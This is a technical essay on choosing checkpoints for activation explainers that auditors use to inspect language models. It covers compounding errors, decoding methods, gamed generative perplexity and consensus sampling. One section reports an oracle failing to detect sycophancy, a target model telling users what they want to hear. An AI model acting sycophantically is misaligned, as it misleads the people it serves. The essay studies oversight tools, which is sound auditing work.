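The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen for a sequence-prediction task in which each token depends on the one before. With an error rate of 1 per cent on correct prefixes, the formula gives about 52 expected mistakes in 150 tokens, compared with 1.5 under teacher forcing.

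If mistakes can be put right, the cost grows much more slowly. Suppose the learner makes one wrong choice and the expert then takes over. Let *u* be the most that this one choice can add to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$$

If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with *T*. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, *u* is about as large as *T*, so the extra cost again grows with *T*².

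However, the error rate ε′ in this second bound is an average over the situations that the learner itself reaches, and a held-out loss doesn't measure that average. A checkpoint could have a very low error rate on reference prefixes and a high one on prefixes it generates itself. The linear bound would then guarantee little, even for a task where recovery is easy.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It runs the learner, records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds these examples to the training data and retrains the learner. Someone applying DAgger to an activation oracle would have to write correct continuations for many answers that had started wrongly. The reinforcement learning stage of an NLA comes closer to DAgger because it trains the verbalizer on its own explanations.

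### One error in a hundred tokens

Suppose an explainer has a 1 per cent chance of error at each token as long as the prefix is correct, and that in free generation every token after the first error is wrong too. The chance that an answer of *T* tokens contains no error is 0.99 to the power *T*. The last two columns give the average number of wrong tokens under teacher forcing and in free generation.

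| Tokens | Answers without an error | Wrong tokens, teacher forcing | Wrong tokens, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 150 | 22% | 1.5 | 73 |

Only 22 per cent of 150-token explanations contain no errors, compared with 90 per cent of 10-token answers. On average, almost half of a long explanation comes at or after its first mistake. The error rate per token, which a held-out score reflects, is the same in every row.

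This calculation assumes that the chance of error is the same for every token and every input. *Beyond Exponential Decay*, a 2025 paper on error accumulation, traces the popular version of the argument to Yann LeCun and argues that it is accurate only if errors are independent. Errors are not independent when a model processes all its earlier output at each step, and the paper cites evidence that error rates can even fall at some points in a text.

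The objection matters for explainers because some activations are probably much harder to describe than others. Suppose nine activations in ten cause no errors and the tenth causes errors in 10 per cent of tokens. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of 150-token explanations are free of error, and the rest contain about 15 errors each. An average loss can't distinguish this explainer from the one in the table.

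### Do language models recover?

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They needed an expert whose probabilities they could compute for any prefix, so they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They gave the original model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and let it continue each one to a total of up to 512 tokens.

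Researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's next-token probabilities and the model's at each position, both on true prefixes and on prefixes the model had generated. The total error over *l* generated tokens grew almost with the square of *l*. If mistakes did not accumulate, the total would be *l* times the average error per token on true prefixes. It exceeded that figure by 61 per cent with greedy decoding and by 39 per cent with sampling at temperature 1.

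The growth has the shape the theory predicts but is far smaller than the worst case, which would multiply the error by hundreds at this length. Arora and colleagues also report that the excess grew almost linearly. If the line starts at zero and the figures above apply to the full length, a 150-token text would have an excess of roughly 18 per cent with greedy decoding and 12 per cent with sampling.

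They also argue that perplexity does not capture the accumulation of errors. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per step on true prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per step on generated ones. The first correlation is close to 1 almost by definition, since the two quantities differ by little more than a constant. The second was measured across different lengths of text from a single model, so it supports the claim that perplexity fails to track how errors build up along a text, but it does not show whether perplexity would rank several checkpoints wrongly.

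He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They reasoned that if a model's own prefixes do harm, replacing them with real text should make the continuation much better. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and gave it a 20-token prompt, followed by a further 20 to 60 tokens from either the real article or the model itself. The model then sampled 20 more tokens.

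On automatic scores, which mostly count the short word sequences that a text shares with real articles, real prefixes improved the continuation by less than 1 per cent. The gain did not grow clearly with the length of the prefix. One score of diversity crept up from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, and the others stayed flat. Human raters, who gave marks from 0 to 5, agreed:

| Prefix length | Quality after real prefix | Quality after model's prefix | Consistency after real prefix | Consistency after model's prefix |
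|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Consistency, or how well the continuation fits what came before, fell slightly more than quality. However, a prefix written by a model is harder to fit because it is less coherent.

He and colleagues then deliberately damaged the real prefixes. Shuffling the words worsened the main automatic score by 6 to 10 per cent. This effect shrank as the model generated more text, which they describe as an ability to recover. They suggest that a model's ordinary mistakes are too mild to take it outside the range of text it can handle.

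Arora and colleagues add up the distance from an expert's probabilities over hundreds of tokens, while He and colleagues mainly grade the next 20 tokens for fluency and fit. A second experiment by He and colleagues is more comparable. In it, a small model learned from a large model's samples. The small model's next-word probabilities were at most 3 per cent further from the large model's on its own prefixes than on prefixes from the large model, and this gap again did not grow up to 60 tokens. At that length, Arora and colleagues' straight line would give an excess of about 5 per cent for sampling, so the results hardly conflict over short texts.

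Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of expert. Arora and colleagues compared a general model with a version specialised in Wikipedia, so any drift from an encyclopaedic style to ordinary web prose would count as accumulated error. By contrast, the small model studied by He and colleagues had learned from the same source that was used to judge it.

Neither study checked whether the text was true. In one of He and colleagues' samples, the model continues its own account of Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam by saying he flew Mitsubishi Zeros, a Japanese wartime fighter. The grammar recovered completely, or was never damaged, but the biography is still wrong. In the second bound, *u* can be small when the cost measures bad grammar and large when it measures false claims, because a false claim stays in the text unless the model later retracts it.

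### When more training data removes the penalty

The bound with *T*² counts wrong choices. Language models train on the logarithmic loss instead, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that this improves the guarantee. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le 4R\,D_H^2$$

In this formula, *J* is the expected reward, not a cost, and *R* is the largest possible total reward. The last factor is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that the learner and the expert assign to entire runs. If a grader marks each answer right or wrong, *R* is 1 and the answer's length no longer appears in the formula.

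The proof relies mainly on the fact that the learner and the expert have produced the same prefix until they first disagree. The chance of at least one disagreement in a whole answer is therefore the same whether it is measured on the expert's prefixes or the learner's. Errors can compound only after the first disagreement, and *R* already limits the harm they can do.

With a fixed number of training answers, the guaranteed distance need not grow with their length. This doesn't contradict the table above, which keeps the error per token fixed. If the distance over whole answers stays the same as they get longer, the error per token must fall. Longer answers also contain more tokens to learn from. But the table still applies to a team that has a finished checkpoint and knows only its loss per token.

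The guarantee also has conditions that explainers may not meet. The class of models must include one that matches the expert, and the complexity of the class must not grow with the length of the task. If the expert varies its choices, as the writer of a reference does when several wordings are equally good, the error shrinks more slowly with more data. When each step has its own reward, the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the length.

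Foster and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks. For a walking figure and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same or fell as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. With the same number of examples, the shortfall grew slightly with length in a simple driving task and more strongly in their one text task, where a small GPT-2 had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the tasks themselves, since tracking more brackets, for example, takes a more complex model. Describing an activation in 150 tokens is also harder than answering yes or no about it, so explainers may be more like the bracket task than the walking task.

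### Neighbouring checkpoints can write different text

Free generation can also make a checkpoint's quality depend on chance. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which pushes the weights slightly off course. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects a simulated walker trained by imitation in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. Validation loss fell smoothly, but the distance the walker covered varied widely, even from one update to the next.

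For one of their transformer models, the reward varied over a range of 0.56 during the middle half of training, on a scale where the expert scores 1. Averaging the weights over recent updates cut the range to 0.10, yet the final loss was 0.013 with or without averaging. The swings in reward also faded towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell to zero. That may help explain why keeping the last checkpoint did so well in Chang and colleagues' comparison, though they did not test this.

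Block and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They took 300 checkpoints, in three groups of 100 consecutive updates, and had each one complete the same 4,000 story openings greedily. Then they counted how often two neighbouring checkpoints produced different completions:

| Part of training (about 18,000 updates) | Ordinary weights | Averaged weights |
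|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 updates | 89% | 5% |
| After 10,000 updates | 77% | 2% |
| After 15,000 updates | 53% | 1% |

The loss barely moved within each group. In one story, a boy and his dog find a ball. Over 23 updates, the completions changed from a quarrel that the boy's mother settles, to a happy game with a new friend, to a frog rescuing the ball, and back to a quarrel. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can change which is more probable, and the rest of the completion then follows from a different word.

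Block and colleagues' language experiment counts a single changed word as a difference and does not grade the stories, so it shows instability but not swings in quality. The distinction may be smaller for an explainer, because at least one of two incompatible accounts of the same activation must be false, whereas two different stories about a ball can both be good.

Foster and colleagues found that validation loss predicted reward very well in one training run of the same walker. The two results are compatible if the loss distinguishes early checkpoints from late ones but not checkpoints close together in training. The type of loss may also matter. When they switched from logarithmic loss to squared error, a cluster of checkpoints had roughly the same loss but very different rewards.

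In Block and colleagues' tests, weight averaging worked best when they updated the average after every training step. When they updated it only every 50 steps, the walker's final reward dropped from 1.00 to 0.41. Engineers should therefore start the average during the run rather than expect to build it afterwards from a handful of saved files.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds a gap between results on true and self-generated prefixes, though its size varies with the kind of output. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies an image-and-text model trained to copy a larger teacher. On 1,000 held-out examples with answers of more than 100 tokens, the paper adds up the divergence between student and teacher, first on reference prefixes and then on the student's own. The gap between the two totals widens with length.

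The held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so this test avoids the style mismatch in the GPT-2 experiment. But a widening gap between two running totals is weak evidence that errors compound. If the student were worse by the same small amount at every token of its own text, the gap would still grow linearly. Only a gap that grows faster than linearly would show that early errors make later ones worse.

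Building on earlier mistakes appears to harm audio models more than text models. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports that a model for cleaning up recorded speech does considerably worse on every quality measure when it continues from its own output instead of the true tokens. The problem is greater for systems that predict several tokens at each step, since any of them can be wrong. A second pass that refines the output removes much of the loss. The paper also notes that such errors may not affect text models significantly.

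### Short answers and long explanations

All this evidence comes from ordinary text models, speech and simulated control, so applying it to explainers is an inference. A one-token yes/no answer has no exposure bias, because the model has no earlier tokens of its own to build on. A five-token phrase leaves little room for it, and an NLA explanation of up to 150 tokens leaves much more. The most harmful early error is probably a wrong subject, because the rest of the explanation elaborates on that subject.

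Training may encourage activation oracles to build on their own mistakes. The writer of a reference answer about a system prompt had read the prompt, so the first words of the answer are reliable evidence for the rest. An oracle that relies on those first words in training will also rely on them in use, when they are its own guess. For example, if it has begun with "Casual", it can sensibly continue with "and friendly". Reference answers also contain few, if any, examples of writers noticing and correcting a mistake.

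Building on earlier mistakes could affect the choice of a checkpoint. In an example with invented probabilities, an explanation names a subject and then makes ten claims about it, with one token deciding each. If the subject is wrong, only 10 per cent of the claims are true.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct subject | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Probability of each correct claim, given the correct subject | 0.90 | 0.85 |
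| Total loss on these 11 tokens | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| False claims in sampled explanations | 34% | 22.5% |

Checkpoint A has the lower loss because teacher forcing always supplies the correct subject before it scores the claims. In free generation, A picks the wrong subject in three out of ten explanations, and most of its false claims come from those. The false claims will be consistent with each other, so an auditor shouldn't treat a single explanation's coherence as evidence that it is true.

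Unlike a model that writes freely, an explainer has the activation in its input at every step, which can help it recover from an early mistake. This probably helps least when the activation is hard to interpret, which is also when a wrong first guess is most likely. Reinforcement learning should discourage NLAs from naming false subjects that worsen the reconstruction, but the finished models still confabulate, so exposure bias can't be the whole cause.

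The method of He and colleagues could test the idea directly. Researchers would have an explainer finish two answers, one that begins with the opening words of a true answer and one that begins with the explainer's own, and grade only the truth of what it adds. They would need to test each candidate checkpoint, since two checkpoints with the same loss may differ in how often they start wrongly and how well they recover.

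## How decoding changes which checkpoint looks best

A checkpoint outputs probabilities, which a decoding method, such as greedy decoding or sampling, turns into text. The auditors' choice of method doesn't affect held-out loss, but it can change which of two checkpoints gives better answers.

### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the finished answer may not be the most probable one overall. Suppose an explainer gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Formal" 0.4. If the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "Formal", greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces an answer with a probability of at most 0.15, missing one with a probability of 0.36.

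Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several unfinished answers at once. With a beam width of two, it would extend both openings by every possible token, keep the two most probable results, then repeat. Translation systems long relied on it, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it.

Pure sampling draws tokens at temperature 1 from the model's full probability distribution. A team can instead lower the temperature or restrict the draw to fewer tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the *k* most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total *p*, such as 0.95. That set may contain a single token when one token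 has nearly all the probability, and hundreds when many words would fit.

The loss uses the checkpoint's probabilities before any of these adjustments, so it comes closest to describing pure sampling. Calculating it from the adjusted probabilities would not work for nucleus sampling, because a single reference token outside the nucleus would have zero probability and make the loss infinite.

An invented example shows how much the decoding method can matter. Two checkpoints answer questions with a single token. Checkpoint A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 on every question and gives five wrong answers 0.11 each. Checkpoint B gives the correct answer 0.9 on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, it gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the correct one.

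| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Correct with pure sampling | 45% | 66% |
| Correct at temperature 0.5 | 77% | 70% |
| Correct with nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| Correct with greedy decoding | 100% | 70% |

B has the lower loss and does much better with pure sampling, but A wins with every other method.

### The most probable text is often bad

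Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of 5,000 web documents and let it continue each one up to a total of 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured the perplexity of each text according to GPT-2 itself:

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
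| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k (*k* = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |

Every row but the last comes from the same weights, so those rows all have the same held-out score. Greedy decoding and beam search get stuck repeating phrases because each repetition makes another more probable, an extreme case of exposure bias. In one example, beam search continued a news story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university until the text ended.

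Text produced by pure sampling rarely repeats itself but often becomes incoherent, because the tiny probabilities of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens add up. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 removes up to 5 per cent of the probability at each step, so in a 150-token explanation, pure sampling could draw seven or eight tokens that nucleus sampling would exclude. NLA verbalizers sample at temperature 1, so this risk applies to them, although their reinforcement learning uses the same setting and should discourage tokens that spoil the reconstruction.

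*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability under the true distribution. This keeps out words that make no sense in context, but a false claim about an activation can still get through because every word in it may make sense in context.

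Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ruled out poor searching as the explanation for the bad text in translation. Beam search examines only a few candidates, so they used a search that always finds the most probable output. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so this search can abandon any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, greedy decoding scored 29.3, beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3, and the exact search scored 2.1. Beam search did well partly because it missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences.

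An empty output can be more probable than a good translation because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7 at every token, its total probability is about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable, even though sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that this can happen even to a perfectly trained model. Suppose a small share of the training answers are bad, drawn from ten stock outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the most probable as long as bad answers make up less than a third of the data. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, a share of one in a trillion is far more than enough to make a bad one the most probable. In the paper's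 tests, the most probable output of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent.

Sampling is vulnerable to a different kind of noise. If each word in the training stories has a one-in-ten chance of being randomly misspelled, a sampled 100-word story contains ten misspellings on average, while the most probable story has none. A team therefore can't tell whether sampling or choosing the most probable output suits an explainer better without knowing what kind of mistakes the explainer makes.

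### Ratings that rise and then fall

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had 146 crowdworkers rate the quality of 100 continuations written by a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Ratings rose with the log-probability of the text up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. Each continuation was 30 tokens long, so −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. In their examples, a continuation at −229 is gibberish, one at −74 is reasonable, and one at −14 only repeats the prompt.

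The turning point is approximate because it is based on only 100 texts, and it varies with the prompt. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the model's own samples had a log-probability above −58, so sampling almost never reaches the trap, while a method that maximises probability leads straight to it.

Zhang and colleagues collected over 38,000 paired ratings to compare decoding methods at equal levels of diversity. The methods were about equally good at high diversity, but at low diversity nucleus sampling beat top-k sampling, which beat temperature alone. Comparing one method at a low-diversity setting with another at a high-diversity setting therefore mostly measures the effect of the settings.

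### Generative perplexity is a different measure

The likelihood trap concerns the probability of text a model generated, whereas held-out loss is measured on reference text. Papers can report either quantity as "perplexity". Generative perplexity scores generated text with a separate, fixed language model, often GPT-2 Large. Researchers use it mainly for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens in parallel, because computing the exact probability of a reference text with these models usually takes too much computation.

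Let *P* be the distribution of reference texts, *Q* the checkpoint's distribution, *G* the distribution of the texts it generates under some decoding method, and *R* the fixed scorer. For texts of *T* tokens, the logarithms of the two measures are

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{1}{T}\left[H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)\right]$$

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{generative}} = \frac{1}{T}\left[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,R)\right]$$

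The entropy *H*(*P*) is the same for every checkpoint, but *H*(*G*) falls when a model's output becomes less varied. A model would get the best possible generative perplexity by always outputting the one text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) exploited this with four generators that involve no training. One of them cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, beginning with a comma and "the", and outputs the same list every time. Its generative perplexity was 19.6, compared with 19.3 for the best trained diffusion model, 35.3 for an ordinary autoregressive model and 17.1 for real text. On a second corpus, a 64-token version scored 29.4, better than every trained model and better than real text, which scored 56.9. Researchers often report the variety of words within each text as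 a safeguard, but the 400-token list had the highest variety of all.

A generator with only one output can't get a good held-out loss this way, because it gives every other reference text a probability of zero. Held-out loss has the opposite weakness. The mixture with 99 per cent noise described earlier would have a very poor generative perplexity despite its good held-out loss. A team that scored an explainer's output by generative perplexity would reward stock phrases that fit any activation.

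### Similar perplexity, different text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, changed how a model writes while hardly changing its held-out perplexity. Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss for each token *c* in a set *C* of unwanted tokens:

$$-\sum_{c\in C}\log\left(1-p(c \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

The penalty grows as an unwanted token becomes more probable. In the token-level version, *C* contains the words that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and the penalty applies to any repeated four-word sequences in it.

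They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles, kept the checkpoint with the best validation perplexity, and fine-tuned it for 1,500 steps with the sequence-level penalty. The table gives the share of four-word sequences in 100-word continuations that were repeats:

| Training | Held-out perplexity | Repeats, greedy decoding | Repeats, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.64 | 44.2% | 52.3% |
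| Token-level penalty | 26.91 | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 25.42 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Both penalties | 26.72 | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Human text | – | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Selecting by perplexity would put the ordinary model ahead of the one with both penalties. When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the penalised model's text in 82 per cent of comparisons. When the ordinary model used nucleus sampling instead, that figure fell to 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant preference. Better decoding therefore closed much of the gap for crowdworkers, although a smaller group of language researchers preferred the penalised model's text in 83 per cent of the same comparisons.

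These models had different training objectives, so they differ more than neighbouring checkpoints do. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also argues that the token-level penalty can make irrelevant words more probable as a side effect.

### Looping and vagueness in newer models

Better training data and larger models have reduced repetition in ordinary chat models, but repetition has returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics. All of them looped at low temperatures. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 per cent. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped very little.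 Raising the temperature removed most loops, but smaller models still wrote much longer responses than the larger model they had learned from.

An auditor can easily spot a loop, but one of the causes of looping that Pipis and colleagues identify could do more harm in an explainer because it need not produce any visible fault. Suppose that, for some kind of activation, 30 per cent of the reference answers are the same general remark and 70 per cent name a specific topic. If five topics are equally common and the explainer can't distinguish between them, it minimises its loss by giving each topic a probability of 0.14 and the general remark 0.30. With greedy decoding, it always makes the general remark. With pure sampling, it names a topic 70 per cent of the time and is wrong in four out of five of those cases.

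*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) sets out to address the main complaints about AOs, including vagueness and hallucination. In this example, changing the decoding method replaces one of these problems with the other, and only better information about the activation would help with both.

### When the ranking of checkpoints reverses

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, provide direct evidence that the best checkpoint depends on how people use it. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others after each of four epochs. The model gave its answers without any written reasoning. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the sampled answers was correct:

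| Epoch | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The checkpoint from the last epoch performs best with a single sample and worst with 16 or more. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. A checkpoint that puts all its probability on the right answer for half the questions, and on a wrong answer for the rest, solves 50 per cent however many samples are drawn. One that gives every right answer a probability of 0.1 solves 10 per cent with one sample but over 99 per cent with 50.

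Counting a problem as solved when one of thousands of attempts succeeds assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. An auditor usually can't tell which claim about an activation is correct, so a wide spread of guesses is less useful to them. It is more useful to an automated auditor that can follow up many leads and discard the false ones.

Other recent results show no such reversal. *CADENA* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a model that reconstructs the steps of a computer-aided design, one from supervised training and one from reinforcement learning. The paper tests both with greedy decoding, then with a method that samples twelve candidates for each step and keeps the one that best matches the target shape. On one dataset, switching to the sampling method raised the supervised checkpoint's score from 63.3 to 70.0 and cut its invalid designs from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent.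 The reinforcement-learning checkpoint stayed ahead under both methods.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), switching from greedy decoding to temperature 0.7 changed the measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning by 0.2 or 0.7 points, depending on the baseline, across five models and 500 mathematics problems. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The exact temperature may matter little when a task has one short correct answer and each model gets a single attempt.

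### When "No" hides a useful signal

A model's probabilities can also reflect knowledge that is missing from its generated answers. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an AO could detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from activations recorded while the target model was reasoning. The AO's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. The oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question.

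The researchers then scored each case by the difference between the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for "Yes" and "No". The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen sycophantic case would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

As an invented example, suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 in every sycophantic case and 0.1 in every honest one, and the two are equally common. Greedy decoding always produces "No" and is right half the time. Sampling at temperature 1 is right 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because "No" is still more likely in both cases. Moving the threshold so that the oracle reports "Yes" whenever its probability exceeds 0.2 would make it right every time.

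Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes/no questions, partly because it changes less with the wording of the question. This is sound advice for choosing a checkpoint if the auditors will also use the logits. With some labelled cases they can set a threshold, and without any they can still read the highest-scoring transcripts first. But for auditors who only read the generated word, accuracy is the relevant figure, and at 0.50 they would get almost nothing from this oracle on this task.

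### Keeping only the answers that samples agree on

Auditors can also get some idea of how reliable an answer is without access to the logits, by asking the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues call this consensus sampling. They sampled ten answers to each item of the secret-word game at a non-zero temperature and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. The filter kept 19.4 per cent of the items. The answers it kept were right 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for a single answer without the filter.

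In a thousand such items, an auditor who took one answer for each would get about 466 right and 534 wrong. With the filter, the auditor would get 183 right and 11 wrong, and have no answer for the other 806. The filter is useful when a false lead takes hours to follow up, but it is a poor choice when the aim is to miss nothing. A lower threshold keeps more items and lets through more errors.

The filter removes errors that the oracle makes inconsistently. A wrong word with a probability of 0.5 appears in at least eight of ten samples only about 5 per cent of the time, while one with a probability of 0.9 does so 93 per cent of the time. An oracle strongly biased towards answering "No" would therefore pass the filter easily even when it is wrong. Ten runs of greedy decoding would not remove these errors either, because they would normally all give the same answer.

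Overconfidence matters more with consensus sampling than with greedy decoding. Two checkpoints can have the same greedy accuracy, but if one gives its wrong answers probabilities close to 1, its samples will usually agree on them and the filter will remove few of them. Chen and colleagues found that confidence in the greedy answer grew over training and that many of the confident answers were wrong, so an earlier checkpoint might well be the better choice for an auditor who relies on agreement between samples.

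Secret words are easy to compare, but with long explanations, someone has to judge whether two differently worded claims agree. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) proposes using beam search to generate the answers for this kind of consistency check, which would be another decoding setting to test.

### Matching the comparison to the audit

Checkpoints should therefore be compared under the settings auditors will use. These include the decoding method, its temperature or cut-off, the length limit, the number of samples, and any rule for turning several answers or a logit into a finding. If an NLA will be sampled at temperature 1, testing it with greedy decoding could favour the wrong checkpoint. Testing an oracle with a single sample could do the same if its users will require eight answers out of ten to agree.

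If auditors can choose the temperature, each checkpoint should run at its own best temperature, which the team can find on a separate set of questions. In the invented example at the start of this section, the team would select checkpoint B if it ran both checkpoints at temperature 1, although A answers every question correctly with greedy decoding. If the auditors later change their settings, the team needs to repeat the comparison.

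## When lower loss fails to make an explainer more useful

A held-out loss measures how well a checkpoint predicts its reference answers, so it can't be a better guide than those answers. This is a serious limit for explainers, because their references are substitutes for a true reading of the activation. A reference might be a language model's summary of the text or the tokens next to the activation. Some of these references are false or vague, and others are easy to predict without the activation.

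A short formula shows how much of the loss can have nothing to do with the activation. Let *Y* be the reference answer, *A* the activation and *C* everything else in the explainer's prompt, including the question. The lowest possible expected loss on a whole answer is the conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *A*, *C*), and

$$H(Y \mid A, C) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; A \mid C)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest loss an explainer could reach without the activation. The second, the mutual information, is how much the activation can lower that loss. Neither term depends on whether the answers are true.

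Suppose 90 per cent of the users in a dataset write in English, and an explainer must say whether a particular user does. An explainer that ignores the activation and always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that gives both answers equal probability. This is more than half of the possible reduction in loss, but with greedy decoding the explainer always answers "Yes", so it never identifies a user who writes in another language.

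### Training on deliberately false descriptions

A verbalizer can fit false descriptions almost as well as true ones. The evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang and Turner, reported in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 web documents instead of the usual 100,000, and varied only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

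For the ordinary NLA, Claude wrote the usual kind of summary, limited to two or three features of the text. For the other NLA, Claude identified such features and then had to write related statements that were entirely false. For example, one snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras (Latin American textile pictures), and Claude wrote that they originated in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Despite this requirement, Claude almost always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and some of its other statements were partly true.

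The researchers then collected explanations of 1,000 snippets that neither NLA had trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 against the snippet. The researchers told it to give partial credit generously and skip any claim it could not check. They call a true claim "plausible" because a statement can be true of the text without describing what the target model computed.

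| | Ordinary descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer's loss after the warm start | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The losses correspond to perplexities of 4.0 and 4.2, which are close even though the two models' rates of plausible claims differ by a factor of more than 250. Each loss measures how well a verbalizer fits its own set of descriptions, so the experiment shows that a low loss is not evidence of truth unless someone has checked the references. It doesn't show that a loss on shared references would favour the NLA trained on falsehoods, which would very probably do much worse than the ordinary one at predicting true descriptions.

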